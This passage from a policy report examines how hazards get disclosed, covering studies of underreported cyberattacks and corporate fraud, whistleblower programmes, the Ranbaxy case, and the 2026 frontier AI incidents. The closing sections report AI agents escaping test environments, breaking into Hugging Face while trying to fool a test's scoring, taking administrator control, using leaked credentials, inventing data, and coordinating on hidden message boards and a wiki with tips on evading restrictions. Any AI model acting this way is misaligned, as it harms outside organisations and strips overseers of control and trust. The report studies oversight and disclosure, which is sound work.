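The best evidence on whether companies report cyberattacks comes from before Item 1.05, when SEC guidance already told them to disclose material attacks. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company had known for at least two days but said nothing until somebody else found out. The researchers treated the other 86 attacks as immaterial. Excluding those, companies withheld about a quarter of the 190 attacks, and the true share is probably higher because the data can't include withheld attacks that outsiders never discovered.

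The withheld attacks were also worse. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after it disclosed an attack itself, compared with 3.56% when outsiders exposed an attack it had withheld. Part of that difference could be investors punishing concealment, but the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of stolen records also showed that the withheld attacks were more severe.

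Amir and his co-authors explain this with a model that the economist Ronald Dye published in 1985. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether there was no attack or the manager is hiding one, so they discount the share price slightly for the second possibility. A manager who discloses an attack suffers the whole loss from it, while one who stays silent suffers only the discount. It therefore pays to disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones. At the cut-off between the two, the manager loses the same either way:

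loss at the cut-off = probability that the manager is hiding an attack, as investors see it × average loss from a hidden attack

Disclosed attacks cause losses anywhere between zero and the cut-off. If those losses are evenly spread, the cut-off is twice their average of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44% by 3.56% gives 40%. On this estimate, managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. Without the assumption of an even spread, the probability is still at least 20%, because the cut-off can't be smaller than the average disclosed loss.

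Either figure is discouraging for frontier AI, because a company risks least by staying silent when outsiders have no reason to suspect anything, and outsiders know very little about what happens to a model before release. Amir and colleagues also found that the companies that withheld information about attacks had fewer financial analysts following them and weaker corporate governance.

The wording of the duty also seems to matter. In a later study of insider trading, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) compared companies under different state laws on reporting cyberattacks. Managers were less likely to trade on their knowledge of an undisclosed attack when the law clearly required them to report it than when the threshold left more to their discretion. The study measured trading rather than the number of attacks disclosed, so it supports clear triggers only indirectly. Item 1.05 leaves a good deal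 to discretion because it relies on the company's own view of materiality.

### How much fraud stays hidden

Unlike most cyberattacks, corporate fraud is committed by the company itself, or at least by the managers who sign its reports, so nobody expects them to disclose it voluntarily. Undetected fraud is hard to study because it leaves no record to count. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to get around this problem.

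Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron. After Enron's fraud led to Andersen's collapse, all of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to search the old accounts for problems. Journalists searched too, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Dyck and his co-authors looked only at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so this scrutiny, which the managers didn't foresee, could not have deterred them.

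The calculation assumes that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies before the collapse, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. If, for example, investigators then exposed fraud at 3% of those clients and at 1% of other companies, the true rate would be 3% in both groups, and the normal chance of detection would be one in three.

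Those percentages are invented, but the study's best estimate of the detection rate is also about a third, at 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). The rate depends on what counts as fraud: it was 29% for securities fraud that auditors had exposed, 34% for accounts that companies later had to correct, 47% for securities fraud of all kinds and 52% for misconduct that led to SEC enforcement releases. Dyck and his co-authors use the best estimate to calculate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They mean alleged fraud, because the companies settled out of court and nobody proved intent.

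If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, the study would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden. The researchers compared them with other companies on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. Some of those measures count only fraud that was caught, so a lax auditor would have kept them low, but others are based on suspicious patterns in the accounts themselves. The second assumption, that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's old clients, makes the study understate how much stays hidden. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of those frauds, normal detection would be about 26% instead of 33%. Scrutiny of other companies also rose after Enron, which makes detection look better than it normally was.

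The estimate has changed over the years. The 2014 draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies was engaged in fraud. Both versions describe a period that ended around 2005. Detection may have improved since then, because Congress introduced the officers' certification only in 2002, partly because of Enron, and rewards for whistleblowers came later. No auditor of Andersen's size has collapsed since, so nobody has been able to repeat the experiment.

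Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on company reports alone. Most of the fraud went undetected even though these were large companies with audited accounts, and their shareholders had money at stake and the right to sue. AI developers' safety tests have no comparable auditor. Developers may also break their reporting duties by mistake, which the fraud study barely covers.

### Why a danger to the public may not count

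Even if companies complied perfectly with securities law, a government would still not have enough information about AI, because the law protects investors. Under that law, a danger to other people matters only to the extent that it could reduce the company's value.

If a developer worth $500 billion finds a 1 in 1,000 chance that its new model will contribute to a disaster costing $5 trillion, the expected harm to the public is $5 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 million, or 0.1% of the company's value. Share prices often move by more than that in a day. Investors might still want to know about a small chance of losing everything, and courts don't apply the *Basic* test as strict arithmetic. But the calculation leaves out nine-tenths of the expected harm, which falls on people who own no shares.

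The cyber rule has a similar gap because it covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own computer systems or the information in them. If a developer's model breaks into another company's systems, the victim may have to file an 8-K, provided it is listed and the damage is material to it. The developer may have nothing to report under Item 1.05 unless its own systems were also at risk.

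The SEC could in principle write a rule about AI hazards, but it is moving away from rules of this kind. In 2026 it proposed to rescind the climate-related disclosure rules it had adopted in 2024. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants disclosure to have "materiality as the North Star" and to avoid "dictating corporate behavior", according to a statement quoted in Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). A duty to report dangerous capabilities for the public's sake would be hard to reconcile with either aim.

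### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shows how much securities disclosure can reveal about a frontier developer's hazards. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail.

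Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes several of the warnings about internal deployment. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, and misbehaviour by a model used internally "could undermine that work". Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". Anthropic did better in these passages than Yahoo or Unisys had, because it stated as fact that break-ins had happened.

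The break-ins were already public by then, however. Anthropic had disclosed three of them on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and the fourth on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These posts give details that would be more useful to a safety regulator, such as the misconfiguration that connected the tests to the internet and the number of records the company searched. Anthropic began the search after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, much as a scandal elsewhere had led people to look for existing problems at Andersen's clients. The search found an incident from as early as January.

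Anthropic's regular risk report is more specific too. SiliconANGLE reported that the August edition is 186 pages long and raises the estimated risk of a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". The SEC's rule on risk factors requires companies to discuss what makes investing in them risky, but it doesn't require estimates like this or test results.

Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls it unusually candid. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and treats misaligned models mostly as an ordinary business problem. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes much of the document as repetitive boilerplate. Both have a point. A warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is extraordinary for a share offering, but a company can defend itself against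 a later lawsuit by showing that it warned investors, so leaving a warning out can cost far more than adding one. The result is close to the avalanche of information that the Supreme Court wanted to avoid, and a reader can't easily tell whether a given warning reflects the engineers' worries or was added by lawyers.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that the filing presents the harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He suggests a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the harms to everyone else. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation offers some basis for one, since Delaware law requires such companies to balance their shareholders' interests against those of other people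 their conduct affects. That duty doesn't make the SEC responsible for checking how dangerous Anthropic's models are. The cover of the S-1 carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the "accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

The filing also happens only once. After its shares start trading, Anthropic will have to update investors through periodic reports and 8-Ks, but it would have to disclose a new break-in by one of its models before its next periodic report only if the break-in fitted an item on the 8-K list. The four known cases did so little damage relative to Anthropic's size that a fifth like them might not appear in a securities filing for months.

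## What have whistleblowers revealed in other industries, and how fast?

Company reports leave out much of what a regulator would want to know, so other people have to supply it. Researchers have studied these sources most closely in corporate fraud, because large frauds tend to end in a lawsuit and hundreds of news stories, which researchers can use to work out who exposed them. Employees expose fraud more often than auditors or the SEC do, but they account for a minority of cases. Even a detailed tip can take years to produce results.

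### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed small or foreign companies, dismissed cases, cases that settled for less than $3 million, and a few other groups. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed the fraud. Sometimes it was the company's own board or management, usually after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. The other 152 cases divide as follows.

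| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Others | about 11% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose jobs include finding fraud, together exposed fewer than a fifth of the cases. Dyck and his co-authors think this is partly because employees and industry regulators come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while the SEC has to look for it. Journalists matter more in the biggest scandals, which help a reporter's career the most. When the researchers weighted each case by the fines and settlements it led to, the journalists' share rose to 24%.

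The employees' share may be too low, because the study credits whoever set events in motion. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the Enron whistleblower. The researchers acknowledge that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the people they credited, so some of the journalists' cases could have begun as leaks.

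Rewards seem to bring employees forward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has cheated the US government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies are especially vulnerable to these suits because the government pays so many medical bills. Employees revealed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Those percentages imply about 7 of 17 healthcare cases and 19 of 135 others. The healthcare figure therefore rests on very few cases, but the difference is statistically significant and persisted after controlling for other features of the industries.

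In 2002 Congress gave employees of listed companies new protection against retaliation but no reward for reporting, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more fraud afterwards. Auditors did respond when new rules that year gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud, and their share of the cases rose from 6% to 24%. The data end in 2004, so the study could have missed a slow effect on employees.

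### What the tip statistics leave out

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly studies frauds that people commit against their own employers, such as embezzlement. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the detection of 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Earlier editions had similar results, which people often summarize as tips uncovering about 40% of fraud.

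The survey can't support that claim, because it covers only detected frauds that a fraud examiner investigated. Suppose that 1,000 frauds take place and a third are detected, the rate that Dyck and his co-authors later estimated for fraud by large companies. If tips lead to 43% of those detections, they uncover about 143 frauds, or 14% of the total. Employees' tips uncover a little over half of those, or between 7% and 8% of the total. The detection rate for embezzlement may be quite different, but if any fraud goes undetected, tips uncover less than 43% of all frauds.

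The survey's figure for speed has the same limitation. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, but that figure excludes frauds that are still going on unnoticed.

The cases also differ in who the victim is. An employer wants to know if its bookkeeper is stealing, so a report to the company's hotline reaches someone with a reason to act. If the company is hiding something from a regulator, a report to the same hotline goes to the people responsible.

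### How the SEC pays for tips

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person seeking an award must volunteer original information, from their own knowledge or analysis, before the SEC asks them about it. The information must lead to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects.

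The SEC pays more for significant information and for help with the investigation, and it may pay more to people who first used their company's internal reporting system. It pays less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. Without the deduction for delay, a whistleblower might gain by letting a fraud grow, because bigger frauds bring bigger penalties and so bigger awards. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC cut eight awards for unreasonable delay.

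SEC whistleblowers receive confidentiality and can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Announces 2025 Enforcement Results*. The law also forbids employers to retaliate, but the Supreme Court narrowed this protection in 2018. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* explains that it now covers only people who report directly to the SEC. An employee who tells a manager first, as most companies ask, may therefore lack the programme's protection against retaliation when the company learns who is complaining.

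The payments are hard to predict. The SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), but only about $60 million to 48 people in 2025. It then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Yet by the end of that fiscal year it had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). One whistleblower in 2025 identified key witnesses and documents and saved investigators a great deal of time, but received nothing because the SEC had collected no money from the wrongdoers.

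Rewards also bring in many tips that lead nowhere. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, and about 12,000 of them came from two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Including investor complaints and referrals from other bodies, the SEC received 53,753 submissions in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The agency filed 348 enforcement actions in the following fiscal year, according to the SEC (2026). Even if each of those had begun with a different submission, more than 99% of submissions would have led to no action. The 48 awards are a poor guide to how many tips were useful, because an award can come years after the tip and small cases earn nothing.

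An agency that received tips about frontier AI would probably get far fewer than the SEC, since only a few thousand people work at the developers. But it would need staff who could tell an alarming log file from an ordinary one, and people with that skill are scarce and expensive. It would also need to change the SEC's reward formula, which pays whistleblowers a share of the fine, because someone who reported a near miss that led to no fine would receive nothing.

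### What changes when an insider speaks up

Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched US government records of employees' allegations with enforcement cases over false financial accounts. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their staff paid higher penalties and guilty executives spent longer in prison. Compliance Week's *Study*, which describes an earlier draft of the paper, reports that penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long.

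The two versions differ on speed. In the published version, Call and colleagues found that regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. According to JD Supra's *Study Finds Whistleblowers Increase Penalties*, the draft found that whistleblowers lengthened the investigation and enforcement process by about ten months, perhaps because they gave investigators more to look into. Both findings could be true, since a case can start early and still take a long time, but the ten-month figure deserves less weight because it comes from the draft.

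These findings don't prove that the whistleblowers caused the heavier penalties, because employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would have been punished severely anyway. The researchers adjusted for the number and type of violations, but those adjustments can't capture everything that makes one fraud worse than another.

A whistleblower programme may also prevent wrongdoing, because managers know that their staff could report it. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested this in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Their comparison group was companies that already faced possible whistleblower suits under state laws before 2010, because state pension funds owned their shares. The SEC's new programme changed less for these companies. Relative to them, the likelihood of accounting fraud at other companies fell by 12% to 22%, equivalent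 to a drop from 10% of companies to roughly 8% or 9%. This estimate assumes that fraud rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way in the years after the financial crisis.

This kind of deterrence influences people's choices, so it could discourage an AI developer from hiding a test result but would do little to prevent a model's unintended escape from its test environment.

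Most whistleblowers never report to a regulator, but their internal reports are useful too. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from a company that runs internal hotlines for many large employers. Employers whose staff used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and lower government fines in later years. In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article, Stubben and Welch reported that one standard deviation more reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. The reports may not have caused these differences, because well-run companies may attract both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Still, a regulator would be wrong to treat a company with many internal reports as a bad one, or to be reassured by a company with none.

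### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug company and sold generic medicines in the United States and many other countries. In August 2004 its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked a manager named Dinesh Thakur to check the data the company had sent to regulators around the world. According to Katherine Eban's 2013 account in *Fortune*, Thakur's team found invented test results for one product after another. Kumar presented the findings to a committee of the board and resigned soon afterwards. Thakur left in April 2005 and then wrote to the FDA under a false name.

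| Date | Event | Time since the FDA heard |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Thakur starts checking the data | |
| Late 2004 | A committee of Ranbaxy's board hears the findings | |
| August 2005 | Thakur writes to the FDA | |
| February 2006 | FDA inspectors visit one of the Indian factories | 6 months |
| June 2006 | The FDA sends a warning letter about that factory | 10 months |
| February 2007 | Federal agents search Ranbaxy's offices in New Jersey | 1 year 6 months |
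| September 2008 | The FDA blocks imports of about 30 drugs from two factories | 3 years 1 month |
| February 2009 | The FDA announces that one factory falsified data, and stops reviewing drug applications that rely on it | 3 years 6 months |
| January 2012 | Ranbaxy accepts court supervision of its factories | 6 years 5 months |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's American arm pleads guilty to seven felonies, and the company agrees to pay $500 million | 7 years 9 months |

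The FDA heard of the fraud about a year after Thakur began looking and less than a year after the board committee heard of it. The company's own reports would not have revealed it. In its guilty plea, Ranbaxy admitted that annual reports it filed with the FDA in 2006 and 2007 gave false dates for stability tests, which check whether a drug stays effective on the shelf. The FDA had already inspected one of its factories by then.

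Investigators took far longer to prove the fraud than to learn of it. Thakur knew what the data at headquarters looked like, but they had to establish what had happened in factories overseas, and the company had reason not to help them. American patients kept taking drugs from the two factories for three years after the tip, and the FDA approved some new Ranbaxy products during that time.

The value of a fast tip therefore depends on how much evidence the regulator needs before it can act. The FDA could block imports without a conviction, and it did so more than four and a half years before the company pleaded guilty. If it had needed a conviction first, Thakur's warning would have protected nobody until 2013. Even three years would be too slow for frontier AI, where a developer may replace a model within months.

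Thakur sued Ranbaxy under the False Claims Act in 2007 and eventually received about $48.6 million. Dyck and colleagues found a similar average, $46.7 million, for the successful False Claims Act whistleblowers in their sample, but it contains only large frauds.

### Retaliation

In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties as a result. Several said they wouldn't do it again. In 45% of the employee cases, nobody identified the whistleblower individually. These percentages imply that only about 14 people gave their names, so the 82% is a rough figure.

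The real deterrent is probably stronger than these cases suggest, because the people in the sample had decided that speaking up was worth the risk, and those who expected to suffer most presumably kept quiet. Outside experts also take a risk when they speak up. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' fraud was exposed by someone else.

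Confidential channels reduce the risk of whistleblowing, but they work badly when only a few people could have known the information, because the company can guess who reported it. Rewards compensate for the risk, and the healthcare figures suggest that money has more effect than a legal right to sue one's employer after losing the job.

### One person's access and courage

If 50 employees know of a hazard and each independently has a 5% chance of going to the authorities, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If only five know, the chance drops to 23%. Employees of the same company share managers and fears, so their decisions aren't independent and the true chance is probably lower in both cases. At Ranbaxy, the FDA might have heard nothing if Kumar had given the task to somebody more cautious.

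Whistleblowers sometimes act together, which helps with this problem. The SEC describes whistleblowers who jointly exposed their employer's false statements about an investment project and shared a reward of more than $4.5 million. Rewards and reporting channels that employees trust can both raise each person's chance of reporting. If that chance rose from 5% to 15% in the example, at least one of the five employees would report 56% of the time.

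An employee sees only part of a company. An engineer may know that a test failed but not that another team fixed the problem, or may report one falsified file without knowing that there are hundreds. A tip is therefore best used as a reason to investigate. In another SEC case, joint whistleblowers met the agency's staff many times, and their help led the SEC to widen the investigation and the charges. An agency without the power to demand documents would have had trouble following such leads.

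### Mistaken and self-interested tips

Whistleblowers can be wrong, and some have motives other than the public interest. Schneier, in *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement*, warns that companies can use complaints to harm each other, since the SEC doesn't require tips to come from insiders or even to use inside information. He also objects that whistleblowing has become a business. One law practice, led by a former SEC official, had captured about 20% of the programme's awards by 2022.

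The SEC programme's design deals with part of this. A false accusation earns nothing, and the SEC can permanently bar people who keep filing frivolous claims for awards. It barred five in fiscal 2025. In an early draft of their study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that the rewards for exposing fraud against the government increased detection without increasing frivolous suits. A tip with a selfish motive can also still be true. In the final study, short sellers, who act for profit, exposed almost as many frauds as employees did.

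However, that reassuring finding about frivolous suits predates cheap AI. People now use AI to search public data for possible frauds, and *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) reports that new whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act rose from a record 980 in 2024 to 1,297 in 2025. Lawyers expect more companies to face false allegations as a result. AI might also help sort submissions, and Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* suggests using it to rank them by how specific and checkable they are. But a fluent false complaint can also be specific, and someone at the agency would still have to check it against evidence from inside the company.

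## How did the frontier AI incidents of 2026 come to light?

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) repeatedly escaped the environments where frontier developers were training or testing them. Some broke into other organisations' systems. The public learned of these incidents from a victim, outside researchers, a government testing body and the developers themselves. On the published evidence, none of the incidents first came to light through a legally required report or an employee.

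### The known cases

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examined 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026. The table groups the most important of these and adds others from OpenAI's reports and the press. "Unknown" marks any date without firm evidence, and the last column counts from the first day of the incident.

| Incident | When it happened | Company knew | An authority knew | Published | First public source | Start to publication |
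|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Mythos model goes further than asked in an escape test (Anthropic) | April | Unknown | Unknown | By July | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | FBI by 20 July; EU AI Office unknown | 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim | 5 days |
| Long-running model gets out of its test environment (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 20 July | OpenAI | Unknown |
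| Four intrusions during cybersecurity tests (Anthropic) | From January | After 21 July | Unknown | 30 July (three) and 9 September (one) | Anthropic | At least 180 days for the earliest |
| Unauthorised access to outside systems (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Between late July and early September | Meta | Unknown |
| Posts on a German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May–22 June | Unknown, but probably by 21 June | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Reuters | 103 days |
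| Activity at RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unknown | By 18 September | 11 September | Outside researchers | 103–133 days |
| Use of a leaked key, then invented data (OpenAI) | 15 May | Unknown | Unknown | By end of September | OpenAI | At most 138 days |
| Probing of public data providers (OpenAI in two of three cases) | 25 May–21 June | Unknown | Unknown | By end of September | Outside researchers | At most 128 days |
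| Unsanctioned actions in UK government tests (Anthropic and OpenAI models) | 25–28 July | Unknown | Unknown, but it ran the tests | By end of September | UK AI Security Institute | At most 67 days |

The reporting delay can't be calculated for any of these incidents, because no row in the table has firm dates for both when the company learned of the incident and when the regulator did. The known delays before publication range from five days to at least half a year. The shortest was for the only incident in the table that a victim made public.

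### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while trying to cheat on the test.

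Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised the agents were its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on the company's network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models had carried out the attack.

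The company could not have reported its role in this break-in before 20 July, however willing it was to comply, because it didn't know it had one. A reporting deadline that ran from when the company learned of its role would have started four days after the public heard about the break-in. Hugging Face, the victim, also nearly missed the attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that its security software connected the first signals but rated them too low to alert the on-call team.

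OpenAI notified the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, of the Hugging Face attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) confirms the notice but gives no date. In California, an official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack had not met the threshold for a report under state law.

### Who inside OpenAI knew

Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents left notes for each other, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. The on-call staff traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

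On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, removed the agents' access and fixed the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered, although two groups of staff had already seen the board.

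OpenAI describes the people who noticed the activity in May only as "an internal team", so outsiders don't know how many people were in it or whether they told a manager. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It also states that the company's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. No such monitor was running on these tests.

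The length of OpenAI's delay in telling the public depends on whose knowledge counts. It was one day from 20 July, when investigators linked the agents to Hugging Face; 24 days from the on-call staff's decision on 27 June; and about eight weeks from the first observation in late May. The longer figures are a little unfair, because the May and June activity was not yet an attack on another company's production systems. But it was at least a near miss, and a regulator told about it in May would have had six weeks to ask questions before the break-in.

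These staff were also the people who could have blown the whistle, but none of them is known to have done so, perhaps because they didn't think there was much to report. The on-call staff in June judged the activity tolerable, and an employee who reaches that conclusion has no reason to contact a regulator, however good the legal protection.

OpenAI released this history in stages. In its first announcement, it credited its own security team with discovering the activity, which was true of the 19 July alert, but it did not mention the events of May. At a security conference on 5 August, it described message boards going back to May. In its technical report of 26 August, it added that agents had also used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July attack.

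### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the incident. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's own.

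OpenAI set the period they could examine, the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the data they reviewed came from the last seven. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had received
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned about it
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed, a question that OpenAI asked them to add

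The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company had investigated and fixed the problem properly. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The dates it covered left out the activity in May and the later events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own network.

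Within those limits, the investigators had good access. They read about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. When they pointed out that the first batch of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied far more. They estimated that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model that had led the attack.

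The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In July OpenAI had described the models as fixated on obtaining the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. A government that relied on the July announcement would have misunderstood the agents' motive.

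The findings warrant some caution. The investigators had too much data to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. These agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, though the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

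The larger problem is that nobody independent has examined OpenAI's response. The investigators did not see the company's technical report before it was published and had no mandate to check it, so everything known about the internal team in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July comes from OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question.

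### What outside researchers found

On 4 September Reuters reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers. Independent researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had discovered the activity in late August, according to TechSpot. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and that the agents added roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". The agents used the wiki to exchange answers to timed research tasks and advice on evading restrictions.

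The first post on the wiki dates from 24 May, but Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists trial edits on another wiki from 11 May. In June a volunteer moderator noticed the flood of posts and began deleting them, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. On 21 June someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the wiki, and the posts stopped the next day. This is strong circumstantial evidence that someone at OpenAI knew by then, 75 days before the story became public.

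OpenAI admitted on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had always treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a developer intends, as a research matter to describe in technical publications. Its security team, which had a disclosure procedure, had handled the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. If that is right, the wiki stayed secret because of how the company classified it, much as Novo Nordisk's written procedure kept some adverse events from the FDA. Classification isn't the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI stayed silent about the wiki in July and August while publishing repeated updates about Hugging Face.

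The second discovery involved RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. On 11 September researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI had not reported the wiki to the AI Office either.

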